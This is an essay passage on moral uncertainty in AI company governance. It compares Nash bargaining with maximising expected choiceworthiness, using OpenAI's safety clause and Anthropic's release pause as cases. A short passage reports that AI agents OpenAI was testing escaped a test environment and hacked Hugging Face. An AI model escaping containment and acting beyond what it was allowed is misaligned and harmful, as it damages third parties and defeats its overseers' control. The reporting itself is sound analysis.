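Researchers in machine ethics, who try to build moral reasoning into software, face a similar problem. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) point out that a rival system that treats a moral principle as a constraint on plans may find no moral plan. Their own planner ranks moral theories lexically, with ties allowed. An outcome of a plan gives grounds for regret if it violates a theory and another plan could have avoided the violation and was less likely to violate that theory. The planner picks the plan with the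 lowest probability of regret, so it always has an answer. Kolker and colleagues exclude plans that randomise, partly because they consider randomness arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions.

Their test case is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could take some from his neighbour Carla without permission. If he waits for his next delivery, he has a 16% chance of surviving. If he takes hers, his chance rises to 75%, but she has a 25% chance of dying. On a strict lexical ranking with a ban on theft at the top, Hal should wait, whatever the lower-ranked theories recommend. This holds whether the people who chose the ranking were 51% or 99% confident in the ban. Kolker and colleagues contrast their ranking with Ecoffet and Lehman's voting system, which gives each theory a credence.

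### OpenAI's safety-and-security clause

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has a rule roughly like this in its charter. In October 2025 it reorganised its for-profit arm as a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public benefit as well as profit. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the corporation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed, on certain conditions, not to oppose the change.

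One of these conditions is in paragraph 8 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). On "safety and security issues", the corporation's directors must consider only its mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) contains the same condition in nearly the same words.

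This is a case of exclusion in Lee-Stronach's sense. The clause restricts what directors may consider when they decide whether a system is safe enough to release. They have to ignore what investors would lose, even if they are confident that the company owes those investors something. The clause sets no maximum risk and forbids no particular launch. It also doesn't apply to decisions unrelated to safety, so directors can consider investors when they set prices.

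The agreement also gives the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee a veto, in the form of a right of approval over the corporation's actions on safety. The committee can halt the release of a model even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, so its veto can be stricter than a fixed limit. The committee's chair may not be a director of the corporation.

But considering only the mission isn't the same as considering only safety. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and a director might sincerely believe that an early launch would help. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) notes that OpenAI has presented broad release as one of the better ways to make AI safe.

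The clause also matters less if few decisions count as safety issues. The memorandum says that safety issues include everything the committee decides in its official role, but does not define the phrase further. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, complains that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase. If the company treats a launch date as a commercial question, directors can weigh it against investors' returns. Bostrom's parliament has the same gap, because he did not say who sets the agenda.

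The clause was still in the charter in September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, and the corporation had not amended it since the restructuring. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested two delays to model releases and caused others by asking for more information.

Even so, the campaign rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the clause, mainly because of an incident in July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had resumed cyber tests on 7 July, three days after its agents crashed an internal server. The public does not know whether the committee had heard about the earlier warning signs. Because the incident happened during testing, a power to halt releases would not have been enough to prevent it.

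In a moral parliament, the theorist can delete the forbidden options, but OpenAI's directors have to apply the constraint to themselves, and most of them also have commercial responsibilities. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, another critical assessment, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors are also directors of the corporation. The other two are Kolter and Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety and joined in September 2026.

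Both states have since taken action against OpenAI. Delaware's Department of Justice served the company with an investigative subpoena, according to Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Spotlight Delaware, 2026). California sued the Foundation and the corporation on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards, and brings claims under the state's nuisance and unfair-competition laws. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

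California also wants a judge to make OpenAI give up any profits from the allegedly risky practices. Unlike the clause in the charter, such an order would let directors choose the safer option without ignoring investors' interests, because investors would lose money from the dangerous one.

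## The case for maximising expected choiceworthiness instead

Maximising expected choiceworthiness requires the board to say how bad endangering the public would be compared with letting down investors, because the rule needs a common scale. Neither a veto nor a bargain requires that comparison. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leaned towards a version of the rule in their 2019 draft, and MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend it at length in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020).

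One argument for maximising expected choiceworthiness is that people should treat moral uncertainty like any other kind. Suppose someone offers you a bet that pays $1 if the thousandth digit of π is a 7. The answer is a necessary truth, but if you haven't worked it out, you should be willing to pay up to 10 cents for the bet. Moral truths may be necessary too, but that is no reason to stop weighing outcomes by their probability.

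### An unlimited weight on safety

When the parliament considers only safety, the unadjusted rule selects s = 1 once k, the weight on the non-endangerment view's utility, exceeds (1 − p)/p. With a credence p of 0.01, any weight above 99 is enough. No finite weight can represent a lexical view, and as k grows without limit, any positive credence eventually secures full safety. Adding the low-stakes issues lowers the threshold for k to (1 − p)(1 − w)/p.

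MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord discuss the same problem in a case they call Doug's Lie. Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism, on which lying is better by 9.99 units, and 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying. If we represent the ban by giving the lie a value of minus infinity, its expected choiceworthiness is minus infinity too, so Doug must let the ten people die.

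The philosopher Jacob Ross, who first raised the problem, suggested either accepting this conclusion or giving such views at most an infinitesimal credence. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reject both responses. They think absolutism is false, but a credence of zero would mean no evidence could change Doug's mind, and he might well reconsider if all his intellectual peers became absolutists after long reflection. Accepting the conclusion doesn't work either, because Doug should also have some credence in an absolute ban on letting the ten people die. Both options then have infinitely bad expected values, and the rule can't choose between them. The company would be in the same position if its board had even a tiny credence that breaking a contract is absolutely wrong.

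Defenders of maximising expected choiceworthiness mainly reply that ordinary risk raises the same difficulty. You should have some credence in an infinitely good heaven that admits only churchgoers, and nobody has a wholly satisfactory account of what to do about it. They expect the best solution for ordinary risk to work for moral uncertainty as well. This may be right, but it doesn't help a board that has to decide on a launch now.

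They also suggest two other ways to represent absolutism. The first is to treat absolutism as a mere ranking and use the Borda count, which gives a safety level of 0 in the running case. The second is to keep the lexical pairs and divide Doug's credence in utilitarianism between two ways of putting it on the same scale as absolutism. If the two views agree on the value of saving a life, the ten lives belong in the second tier and the ban wins. If they agree instead on how bad a lie is, the ten lives belong in the first tier, where they easily outweigh one lie. Doug should then lie as long as his credence in the second version of utilitarianism is at least one ninety-ninth of his credence in absolutism.

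The second version needs something that matters on both views. Lying is bad on both of Doug's views, but the commercial delegate's utility in the running case has no term for public danger, so nothing fixes the scale. We could add such a term by supposing that, on the commercial view, endangering the public is slightly bad and a delay is much worse, but the result would then depend on how much worse the delay is.

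### Giving each view the same range

Maximising expected choiceworthiness, the closest rival to bargaining, avoids this problem by rescaling each view's utilities to have the same spread. The simplest method, equalising the ranges, gives each view's worst option a 0 and its best option a 1. A delegate then gains nothing by insisting that the stakes are enormous.

If we use s as the non-endangerment delegate's utility, both delegates' utilities in the running case already run from 0 to 1. The commercial delegate wins every low-stakes issue, so the expected choiceworthiness is

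ps + (1 − p)(1 − (1 − w)s).

Each extra unit of safety adds p to expected choiceworthiness and subtracts (1 − p)(1 − w). The rule therefore selects s = 1 if w is greater than 1 − p/(1 − p), and s = 0 if it is smaller. With a credence of p = 0.2, the dividing line is w = 0.75, where every safety level ties. The table compares the results with the Nash figures, p/(1 − w), from the case where the delegates traded low-stakes votes.

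| w, with p = 0.2 | Safety level, Nash solution | Safety level, equal ranges |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.78 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 1 |

At w = 0.5, full safety adds 0.2 to the total and subtracts 0.4, so the non-endangerment delegate gets nothing. At w = 0.8, it still adds 0.2 but subtracts only 0.16, so the delegate gets everything. The Nash solution moves gradually between these results because it depends on proportional gains, and the first increment of safety is a very large proportional gain for a delegate that has none.

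When the views have no true common scale, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord would equalise the variance instead. The variance is the average squared distance of a view's utilities from their mean, so it depends on every option, not just the best and worst. Suppose the options cover all combinations of s and x evenly. The commercial delegate's utilities then bunch together more than the other delegate's, since most options give it a mixture of wins and losses. Equalising the variance stretches them out, which raises the dividing line from 0.75 to about 0.79.

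The variance also depends on which options the board lists. Suppose w is 0.6 and the board lists 100 plans. Ninety-nine launch immediately, at prices that range evenly from the commercial delegate's worst to its best, and one provides full safety at the best prices. The non-endangerment delegate is indifferent between the 99, so its utilities have a small variance and the rule scales them up a lot. As a result, the safe plan wins on this list, although s = 0 wins when the options are evenly spread. If the utilities are scaled to equal ranges instead, s = 0 wins on this list too.

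Equal ranges have a similar weakness. With equal credences and the figures in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, the rule selects the eradication scheme before the philanthropist receives the application for the rat experiment, but cash transfers afterwards, the same switch as under the Nash solution. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest repairing both rules by considering only efficient options when setting the scale.

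The repair puts the non-endangerment delegate at a large disadvantage. Every efficient option gives the commercial delegate all the low-stakes issues, so the commercial delegate's utility ranges only from w to 1. Rescaling that range to run from 0 to 1 makes the commercial delegate's utility 1 − s, where s is the non-endangerment delegate's utility, so w no longer affects the result. The safety level is then 0 whenever p is below a half, even if the launch accounts for only 1% of the commercial delegate's total value.

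### Which decisions to settle together

One of the two main reasons Greaves and Cotton-Barratt preferred expected choiceworthiness is that the Nash solution changes when the agent combines decisions. The table gives the full scores for Jenny's two choices, with utilitarianism first in each pair and commonsense morality second.

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent extinction | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
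| Help homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If Jenny settles both choices together, the Nash solution is the package that scores 9 on both views. If she settles them separately, with equal credences, she should toss a fair coin for each. All four combinations are then equally likely, and the expected score is 0 on both views. She could end up killing one person and giving the money to homeless people, which scores −9 on both views.

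Nobody can consider every decision at once, so a usable theory has to work on smaller problems, but there is no privileged way to divide a life or a company's business into them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that a good theory should give roughly the same answer for many different divisions, and the Nash solution does not. In the running case, the safety level is 0.2 if the parliament considers safety alone and 0.5 if it also considers low-stakes issues with w at 0.6. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore more than double the safety level without changing anyone's moral beliefs or any fact about the launch.

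The voting version of the parliament has the same problem, as the dilemma between narrow and all-inclusive decisions showed. Newberry and Ord admit that such difficulties make people more inclined to favour maximising expected choiceworthiness.

Their common-sense answer is to convene the parliament when the moral stakes are non-trivial and the options are fairly well defined. For the company, this could leave the non-endangerment delegate with nothing to trade, since prices and market entry may not be moral questions, in which case they would never come before the parliament.

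Kaczmarek and colleagues make the more principled suggestion that an agent should choose among all the plans it can decide on now. But a company chooses when to hold its meetings, so its executives can separate the two decisions again by scheduling pricing for January and the launch for June.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that expected choiceworthiness has no direct counterpart to this problem if the issues are separable on every view. This is true if the scale stays fixed. On the scale of Jenny's table, the choice between killing and letting die is worth 1 to utilitarianism and 19 to commonsense morality, while the choice between charities is worth 19 to utilitarianism and 1 to commonsense morality. With equal credences, she should let the two die and fund extinction prevention, whether she decides the issues together or separately.

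However, the problem returns if the company equalises the ranges again for each decision. With a credence of 0.2 and w at 0.8, the safety level is 0 when the board considers safety alone and 1 when it adds the low-stakes issues. This jump is bigger than the Nash solution's, which is from 0.2 to 1. In a footnote, Newberry and Ord compare their dilemma to the choice between narrow and broad ways of normalising utilities.

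Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, study both ways of setting the scale. One uses only the options available now, and the other uses every option that could arise in the setting. They recommend the second for policymakers, who often face a series of yes-or-no decisions and need to be consistent over time. A company's board is in much the same position. Surveying a wide range of possible decisions to set the scale would be demanding, but the board would have to do it only once. That seems easier than predicting how imaginary delegates would negotiate over all those decisions.

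### Tossing a coin for the whole budget

The second main objection to the Nash solution concerns compromise. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine James, who has a fixed budget to divide between reducing poverty and improving animal welfare. He has some credence in a view on which reducing poverty is enormously better value, and some in a view on which improving animal welfare is. Many people in his position want to split the money. Maximising expected choiceworthiness supports a split only if extra spending on a cause brings diminishing returns. Otherwise, by that standard, either James should give everything to one cause or all divisions are equally good.

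The Nash solution seems to do better. If the disagreement point is the worst case and James has 60% credence in the first view, the solution is to give 60% of the money to poverty. But the formula ranks this no higher than tossing a weighted coin and giving the whole budget to poverty with 60% probability. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to divide their donations would be just as happy with the coin. If they wouldn't be, the formula doesn't capture why they want to divide their donations.

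Another of the paper's examples compares two acts. In the first, a fair coin decides which of two views gets 2 and which gets 1. In the second, one view is certain to get 2 and the other 1. If the views share a scale and have equal credence, both acts have the same expected choiceworthiness. With a disagreement point of zero, however, the Nash product is 1.5 for the first act and about 1.41 for the second. The first act scores higher because it gives the views an equal chance beforehand, even though one view ends up with 2 and the other with 1 under either act.

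A defender might reply that if thousands of donors toss coins, their total donations will be divided in about the right proportions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt answer that this uses moral uncertainty to solve a coordination problem, and that we should first settle what an individual ought to do. The reply is even weaker for frontier AI. If five companies each give their safety demands a one-in-five chance of being met, the chance that none of them takes the precautions is about one in three. Even if some do, a careful launch by one company doesn't undo a disaster at another.

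### The independence axiom

The preference for lotteries also conflicts with the independence axiom, which requires that the order of two options stay the same when both are mixed with a third. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, considers an arbitrator who must give an indivisible item to one of two people. The Nash solution is to toss a coin, so the toss must be better than giving the item to either person. But in standard decision theory the value of the toss is the average of the values of its two outcomes, which can't be higher than both.

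Peitler and Schlag prove that no ranking that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms always agrees with the Nash solution. Suppose an item must go to either Ann or Bob, and the Nash solution is to toss a coin for it. If the toss is better than giving the item to Ann, then giving it to Bob must be better than giving it to Ann, because the toss changes the outcome only when Bob wins. But the toss is also better than giving the item to Bob, which by the same reasoning means that giving it to Ann must be better than giving it to Bob, a contradiction.

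Greaves and Cotton-Barratt had already noticed the violation but didn't count it as an objection in itself, since any theory that differs from expected choiceworthiness has to violate some axiom of expected utility theory. Peitler makes it harder to dismiss by supposing that the only randomising device destroys the item with probability c and otherwise gives each person an equal chance of getting it. The Nash solution is then to use the device for any c below 1, even if the item is almost certain to be destroyed.

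Suppose the company can only launch immediately, cancel, or draw lots between the two, and that drawing lots carries a 99% chance of a botched launch, the worst result for both delegates. If the disagreement point is the worst case, launching outright gives the non-endangerment delegate no gain and cancelling gives the commercial delegate none, so the product of their gains is zero either way. The lottery's product is tiny but positive, so the formula recommends the lottery even though it will almost certainly end in the result both delegates like least. A launch plan with an intermediate safety level would avoid this, so the objection applies mainly to all-or-nothing decisions.

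People may still think a coin toss is fairer. Peitler replies that they think so partly because they care how others treat them, a toss is a natural way to break ties, and it restrains a biased arbitrator. The first reason doesn't apply in a moral parliament, since a moral view can't resent being denied a chance to win. The axioms are also easier to defend here than in a dispute between two people, because a single board has to choose.

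Peitler replaces the Nash formula with a sum. Each player's utility is scaled to 0 at the disagreement point and 1 at the best available option, and the solution is the option with the highest total. A weighted version allows for players with unequal power. If the weights are credences and the disagreement point is the worst case over all options, the weighted total is expected choiceworthiness with equal ranges. If the disagreement point is instead the lottery held without a deal, the solution for the running case with w = 0.6 is s = 0.2. The non-endangerment delegate keeps what it expected from the lottery, and the commercial delegate gets the whole gain from trade.

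### Compromise and fanaticism

The main objection to maximising expected choiceworthiness is that it tends to select extreme options. Newberry and Ord imagine two options, each highly choiceworthy on one view and barely conscionable on the other. They think almost any option acceptable on both views would be more appropriate. On a graph with one view's utility on each axis, maximising expected choiceworthiness never selects a compromise below the straight line between the two extremes, and it selects one above the line only for some combinations of credences and scales.

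The point about options below the line is less damaging than it looks. Suppose the credences are equal, the extremes have utilities of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a compromise has (0.4, 0.4). A fair lottery between the extremes gives each delegate an expected utility of 0.5, so both would refuse the compromise. The lottery also ranks higher under the Nash formula.

Maximising expected choiceworthiness can also select a compromise when it is good enough. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord describe Susan, who thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare matters and that it doesn't. One option is permissible on the first view but extremely wrong on the second, another is extremely wrong on the first but permissible on the second, and a third is slightly wrong on both. Susan should choose the third, even though she is certain that it is wrong.

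The two rules give different results when the credences are less even. Consider the launch plan that delivers 70% of the safety for 30% of the commercial cost. With equal ranges, expected choiceworthiness selects it for any credence in non-endangerment between 0.3 and 0.7, the same range in which the Nash solution selects it outright. At a credence of 0.2, the plan scores 0.7 under expected choiceworthiness and an immediate launch scores 0.8, so the company launches immediately with s = 0. The Nash solution still gives the plan a two-thirds chance. Someone who thinks a 20% credence should always have some effect on safety will prefer the Nash solution here, even though that effect depends on a lottery.

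Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider fanaticism the most plausible reason to resist their verdict. They imagine Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects can't suffer. But there are about 10 billion billion insects, so maximising expected choiceworthiness without adjustment could require her to devote nearly all her time and money to them. Bargaining is somewhat more resistant to such results, though this depends on the disagreement point.

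Equalising the ranges removes much of this advantage, but minorities don't always need a higher credence under expected choiceworthiness than under the Nash solution. With w at 0.6, the non-endangerment delegate needs a credence of about 0.29 to secure full safety under equal ranges and 0.40 under the Nash solution. Newberry and Ord also cite the philosopher Nick Beckstead's result that every approach to uncertainty is either reckless about tiny probabilities, too timid about them, or inconsistent across choices. Any of these rules that avoids fanaticism will therefore be too timid or inconsistent.

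Equal ranges also discard the judgement, which many boards would want to keep, that a disaster would be much worse than a late launch. A board willing to compare the two directly doesn't need to give safety infinite weight. With p at 0.2 and w at 0.6, the unadjusted rule selects full safety once the weight k is above 1.6. The non-endangerment delegate could therefore get everything it wants by claiming that full safety is worth twice as much as everything the commercial delegate hopes to gain. It wouldn't have to claim that safety outranks every possible gain.

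## What happens if the delegates do not agree

A bargaining model must specify what happens if the delegates do not agree (the disagreement point), because each delegate judges a deal by how much better it is than no deal. Maximising expected choiceworthiness does not require this assumption. In the running case, the disagreement point matters more than the board's credences, and changing it can move the safety level given by the Nash formula anywhere from 0 to 1.

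### Working out the safety level

As before, the credence in non-endangerment, p, is 0.2, and the non-endangerment delegate's utility is s. In any deal, that delegate still lets the commercial delegate win every low-stakes issue, since this does not reduce safety. The delegates then only have to agree on s.

Let a be the lowest safety level the non-endangerment delegate would accept, which is the level it expects without a deal. Let b be the highest level the commercial delegate would accept. If the commercial delegate expects a utility of d without a deal, b is the level at which 1 − (1 − w)b equals d, so

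b = (1 − d)/(1 − w).

A deal at s gives the non-endangerment delegate a gain of s − a and the commercial delegate a gain of (1 − w)(b − s). The factor 1 − w is the same for every deal, so the Nash solution maximises

(s − a)^p × (b − s)^(1 − p).

The product is largest when p/(s − a) = (1 − p)/(b − s), which gives

s = (1 − p)a + pb,

or 1 if that figure is greater than 1. With p at 0.2, the delegates settle a fifth of the way from a to b.

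If the disagreement point is the worst case over all options, a and d are both 0. Then b is 1/(1 − w), which is 2 when w is 0.5 and 5 when w is 0.8. No safety level can be as high as 2 or 5, but a fifth of the way from 0 to these values is 0.40 and 1.00, respectively.

With a random dictator, we also need to know what the non-endangerment delegate would do about pricing and markets if it won the draw. Suppose its second-tier preferences are the exact opposite of the commercial delegate's. If it wins, it chooses full safety and the commercial delegate's least favourite result on every low-stakes issue, which leaves the commercial delegate with 0. If the commercial delegate wins, it gets 1. Before the draw, a is therefore p and d is 1 − p, so b is p/(1 − w), and the formula gives

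s = p + p²w/(1 − w).

This is 0.24 when w is 0.5 and 0.36 when w is 0.8.

Now suppose the non-endangerment delegate is indifferent about the low-stakes issues and ties go to the commercial delegate. The commercial delegate then gets w from those issues even if the non-endangerment delegate wins the draw. Its expected utility without a deal rises to 1 − p(1 − w), which makes b equal to p. Since a is also p, the delegates have nothing to bargain over, and s is 0.20 whatever the value of w.

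The worst case over efficient options also depends on second-tier preferences. If the non-endangerment delegate is indifferent about the low-stakes issues, the commercial delegate's worst efficient option is full safety, which gives it a utility of w, so b is 1 and s is again 0.20. But if the non-endangerment delegate opposes the commercial delegate even slightly on those issues, its favourite option is full safety with the commercial delegate losing everything else. A delegate's unique favourite is always efficient, so the commercial delegate's worst case falls to 0 and s returns to 0.40 or 1.00.

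The outside defaults are simpler. If the company will launch as planned unless the delegates agree otherwise, the commercial delegate already has a utility of 1 and will accept no safety measures, so s is 0. If the company will not launch unless they agree, the non-endangerment delegate already has full safety and will accept nothing less, so s is 1.

| Disagreement point, with p = 0.2 | a to b, w = 0.5 | s | a to b, w = 0.8 | s |
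|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, all options | 0 to 2 | 0.40 | 0 to 5 | 1.00 |
| Worst case, efficient options, delegates opposed on low-stakes issues | 0 to 2 | 0.40 | 0 to 5 | 1.00 |
| Worst case, efficient options, non-endangerment delegate indifferent | 0 to 1 | 0.20 | 0 to 1 | 0.20 |
| Random dictator, delegates opposed on low-stakes issues | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.36 |
| Random dictator, non-endangerment delegate indifferent | 0.2 only | 0.20 | 0.2 only | 0.20 |
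| Launch as planned | 0 only | 0 | 0 only | 0 |
| No launch | 1 only | 1 | 1 only | 1 |

When the delegates are opposed on the low-stakes issues, replacing the random dictator with the worst case helps the non-endangerment delegate as much as raising the board's credence in that delegate's view from 0.2 to about 0.31 if w is 0.5, or to about 0.39 if w is 0.8.

### A delegate that wants nothing else

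With w at 0.8 and the worst efficient case as the disagreement point, the safety level rises from 0.20 to 1.00 if the non-endangerment delegate has even the slightest preference about prices. This is because a delegate that wants only safety has nothing to concede. The commercial delegate will give ground on safety to avoid losing on prices and markets only if the non-endangerment delegate would otherwise have some reason to oppose it on those issues. The vote trades described earlier also assumed that the non-endangerment delegate would contest the low-stakes issues without a deal.

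The strength of the second-tier preferences makes no difference, because it doesn't change the delegate's favourite option. The same was true when the company decided on pricing alone.

The number of issues on which the delegates disagree matters. Suppose pricing and market entry each account for half the value of the low-stakes issues, and the non-endangerment delegate opposes the commercial delegate on pricing but has no view on market entry. The commercial delegate's worst efficient case is then w/2. In this case, s is 0.30 when w is 0.5 and 0.60 when w is 0.8. With a random dictator, s is 0.22 and 0.28 for the same values of w.

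Because of this effect, two versions of the non-endangerment view that make identical demands about safety can get different amounts of it. If one agrees with the commercial delegate about prices and markets and the other mildly disagrees about both, the one that disagrees gets up to five times as much safety. It seems odd for a company to take more precautions because the people worried about a disaster also happen to dislike its prices.

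Using the worst case over all options removes the jump, but only by counting an option that neither delegate wants, such as full safety at terrible prices. If the non-endangerment delegate is indifferent about prices, this option is no better for it than full safety at good prices, and it is much worse for the commercial delegate. Yet it sets the commercial delegate's worst case and doubles s when w is 0.5. The rat experiment has the same effect in the philanthropist's example. A board therefore has to accept that either pointless options or trivial preferences can change the bargain.

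A delegate in a real negotiation might pretend to care about prices, but moral views can't do this, as the philosopher William MacAskill pointed out in a passage quoted by Rethink Priorities. A decision-maker who misstates what a view recommends is only deceiving herself. The board therefore has to work out what the non-endangerment view implies about prices. A single duty not to endanger the public implies nothing about them, while a complete moral outlook that puts this duty first would have implications for them, perhaps because it also values fairness to customers. The board's 20% credence could be in either, and the table shows that the two lead to very different amounts of safety.

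### When a view with little credence gets its way

The earlier condition for a low-credence view to get its favourite option, p > 1 − w, assumed the worst case over all options. The general version in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt covers any disagreement point. It concerns two options, each the favourite of one view. Call the view with more credence the majority view and the other the minority view, with credences p₁ and p₂. The minority's favourite wins if

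p₂/p₁ > (L₁/G₁) × (G₂/L₂).

According to the majority view, the minority's favourite is worse than the majority's own favourite by L₁ and better than the disagreement point by G₁. According to the minority view, its favourite is better than the disagreement point by G₂, and choosing the majority's favourite instead is a loss of L₂.

The right-hand side is small when G₁ is large. The minority therefore does well when, on the majority view, failing to agree is far worse than giving the minority its way. The minority also does better if, on its own view, the disagreement point is little or no worse than the majority's favourite option, since it then has little to lose if bargaining fails.

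In the running case, the two options are an immediate launch and full safety, and the commercial delegate wins the low-stakes issues under both. This gives L₁ = 1 − w, G₁ = w − d, G₂ = 1 − a and L₂ = 1. If we use the worst case over all options, a and d are 0, and the condition again reduces to p > 1 − w.

Full safety is much harder to secure if disagreement leads to a random dictator than if it leads to the worst case. Under a random dictator, even if the delegates are opposed on the low-stakes issues, w must be about 0.95 before a credence of 0.2 secures full safety. The gap widens at lower credences. A credence of 0.01 secures full safety if the launch accounts for at most 1% of the commercial delegate's value under the worst case, but at most about 0.01% under a random dictator.

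The disagreement point can also be worse for the majority than anything on the agenda. Suppose a deadlock would ruin the company, and the commercial delegate considers the drop from its best outcome to ruin 50 times as large as the drop from its best outcome to its worst available plan. If w is 0.5 and a is 0, a view with 1% credence would then get full safety. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say such results are unsurprising because the majority view is in a very weak bargaining position, but add that this explanation won't reassure anyone who objects to fanaticism.

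They say it is unclear whether the condition holds in the real cases that make people worry about fanaticism, because the answer depends partly on the disagreement point. They also concede that no way of choosing that point seems uniquely compelling.

### Arguments for the candidates

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt test a disagreement point by whether it leads the model to give sensible advice. This works when people agree on what advice would be sensible, but in the running case they don't. Someone who thinks a 20% chance of a grave wrong should stop a launch will prefer the results of one disagreement point, and someone who thinks an 80% credence should prevail will prefer those of another. They would have to resolve this dispute before they could use the model, so the model can't resolve it for them.

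One could instead choose a disagreement point by testing it on less controversial cases. The philanthropist's rat experiment counts against the worst case over all options but not against the random dictator, because a dictator never chooses an option that is worse on every view.

Another advantage of the random dictator is that it fits Newberry and Ord's version of the parliament, where delegates would expect it if nobody traded. It also guarantees the non-endangerment delegate an expected safety level of at least 0.2 and gives less power to whoever sets the agenda. With w at 0.8, adding low-stakes issues raises the safety level from 0.20 to at most 0.36 under the random dictator, compared with 1.00 under the worst case over all options.

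One objection is that the version in Greaves's talk counts credence twice, since credence determines both a view's chance of winning the draw and its exponent in the Nash product. Kaczmarek and colleagues avoid this by using equal exponents. The delegates then settle halfway between a and b, and when they are opposed on the low-stakes issues, the random dictator gives 0.30 and 0.60 instead of 0.24 and 0.36.

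But with equal exponents, the answer again depends on how finely the board divides its views. Suppose the board splits the non-endangerment view into two identical versions, each with a credence of 0.1 and its own delegate. The chances in the draw stay the same, but the product now includes the gain in safety twice. The delegates settle two-thirds of the way from a to b, which raises s from 0.60 to about 0.73 when w is 0.8. It is hard to call the double counting a mistake when removing it creates this dependence.

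The worst case is appealing because it starts each view from the bottom of its own scale, so no view has an entitlement before bargaining begins, and credence enters the calculation only once. The drawback is the unrealistic threat to the commercial delegate noted earlier.

By default, Rethink Priorities lets each view spend its share of the budget. It considers this apt for an organisation whose departments control their own budgets, but less apt for an individual. It also likes that, unlike other methods, this default makes proportional spending the starting point, so only departures from it need explaining. A company resembles such an organisation in some respects. Its safety team may have its own budget, but a launch decision can rarely be divided among teams in the same way.

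Rethink Priorities also mentions two other possibilities, paralysis and My Favourite Theory. In the running case, paralysis gives the non-endangerment delegate exactly what it wants, because a company that is too divided to launch doesn't launch, though Rethink Priorities describes paralysis as an outcome in which no view gets anything. If the board would fall back on My Favourite Theory, the delegate gets s = 0 at credences below a half and s = 1 at credences above it.

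Outside defaults are the most realistic, but they can make credence irrelevant. If the default is to launch, s is 0 even when the board is 99% confident in non-endangerment. If the default is not to launch, 1% confidence in non-endangerment is enough for full safety. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give two examples of outside defaults, doing nothing and doing whatever would be best if morality were set aside. For an AI company, the first plausibly means not launching and the second plausibly means launching.

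Credence matters again if failing to agree wastes something of value, because the delegates can then save it by agreeing, and credence determines how they divide the saving. Suppose that without a deal the company would launch with a safety level of 0.3, and the commercial delegate would also lose half the value of the low-stakes issues. With w at 0.5, a is 0.3 and b is 0.8. The agreed safety level is then 0.40 at a credence of 0.2 and 0.55 at a credence of 0.5.

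### Defaults at AI companies

When people at a real company disagree, the company usually follows its existing plans and policies until someone with the authority to change them does so. Recent decisions at two frontier AI companies illustrate different defaults and concessions, though they are not evidence that either company bargains between moral views.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. While the pledge stood, a dispute about whether to continue without them should have ended in a pause, which is close to the no-launch default. The company dropped the pledge in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the revised policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

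In the running case, such a change could move the safety level from 1 to 0 without changing anyone's moral beliefs. The default also depends on other companies, so the non-endangerment delegate would have a strong position while the company was well ahead and would lose it when a rival caught up.

Anthropic has since slowed down anyway. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused general release of new frontier models. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company also moved early training of its next model from November to January, and will use the time to transfer technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei said that no particular safety or security risk had prompted the training delay, and he called the company's launch delays costly.

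If the default is to launch as planned and every delay hurts investors, the Nash formula allows no concession like this. One explanation is that some delays don't hurt investors. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Unlike the commercial delegate in the running case, actual investors may worry about accidents and lawsuits. If investors would choose some delay themselves, the two delegates agree on that much and need to bargain only over any further delay. A single rise in the share price is weak evidence that investors want a delay, particularly for a company that had been listed for less than two weeks.

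Amodei still treats continued development as the normal course. In a passage quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He also wrote, however, that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI could be built safely.

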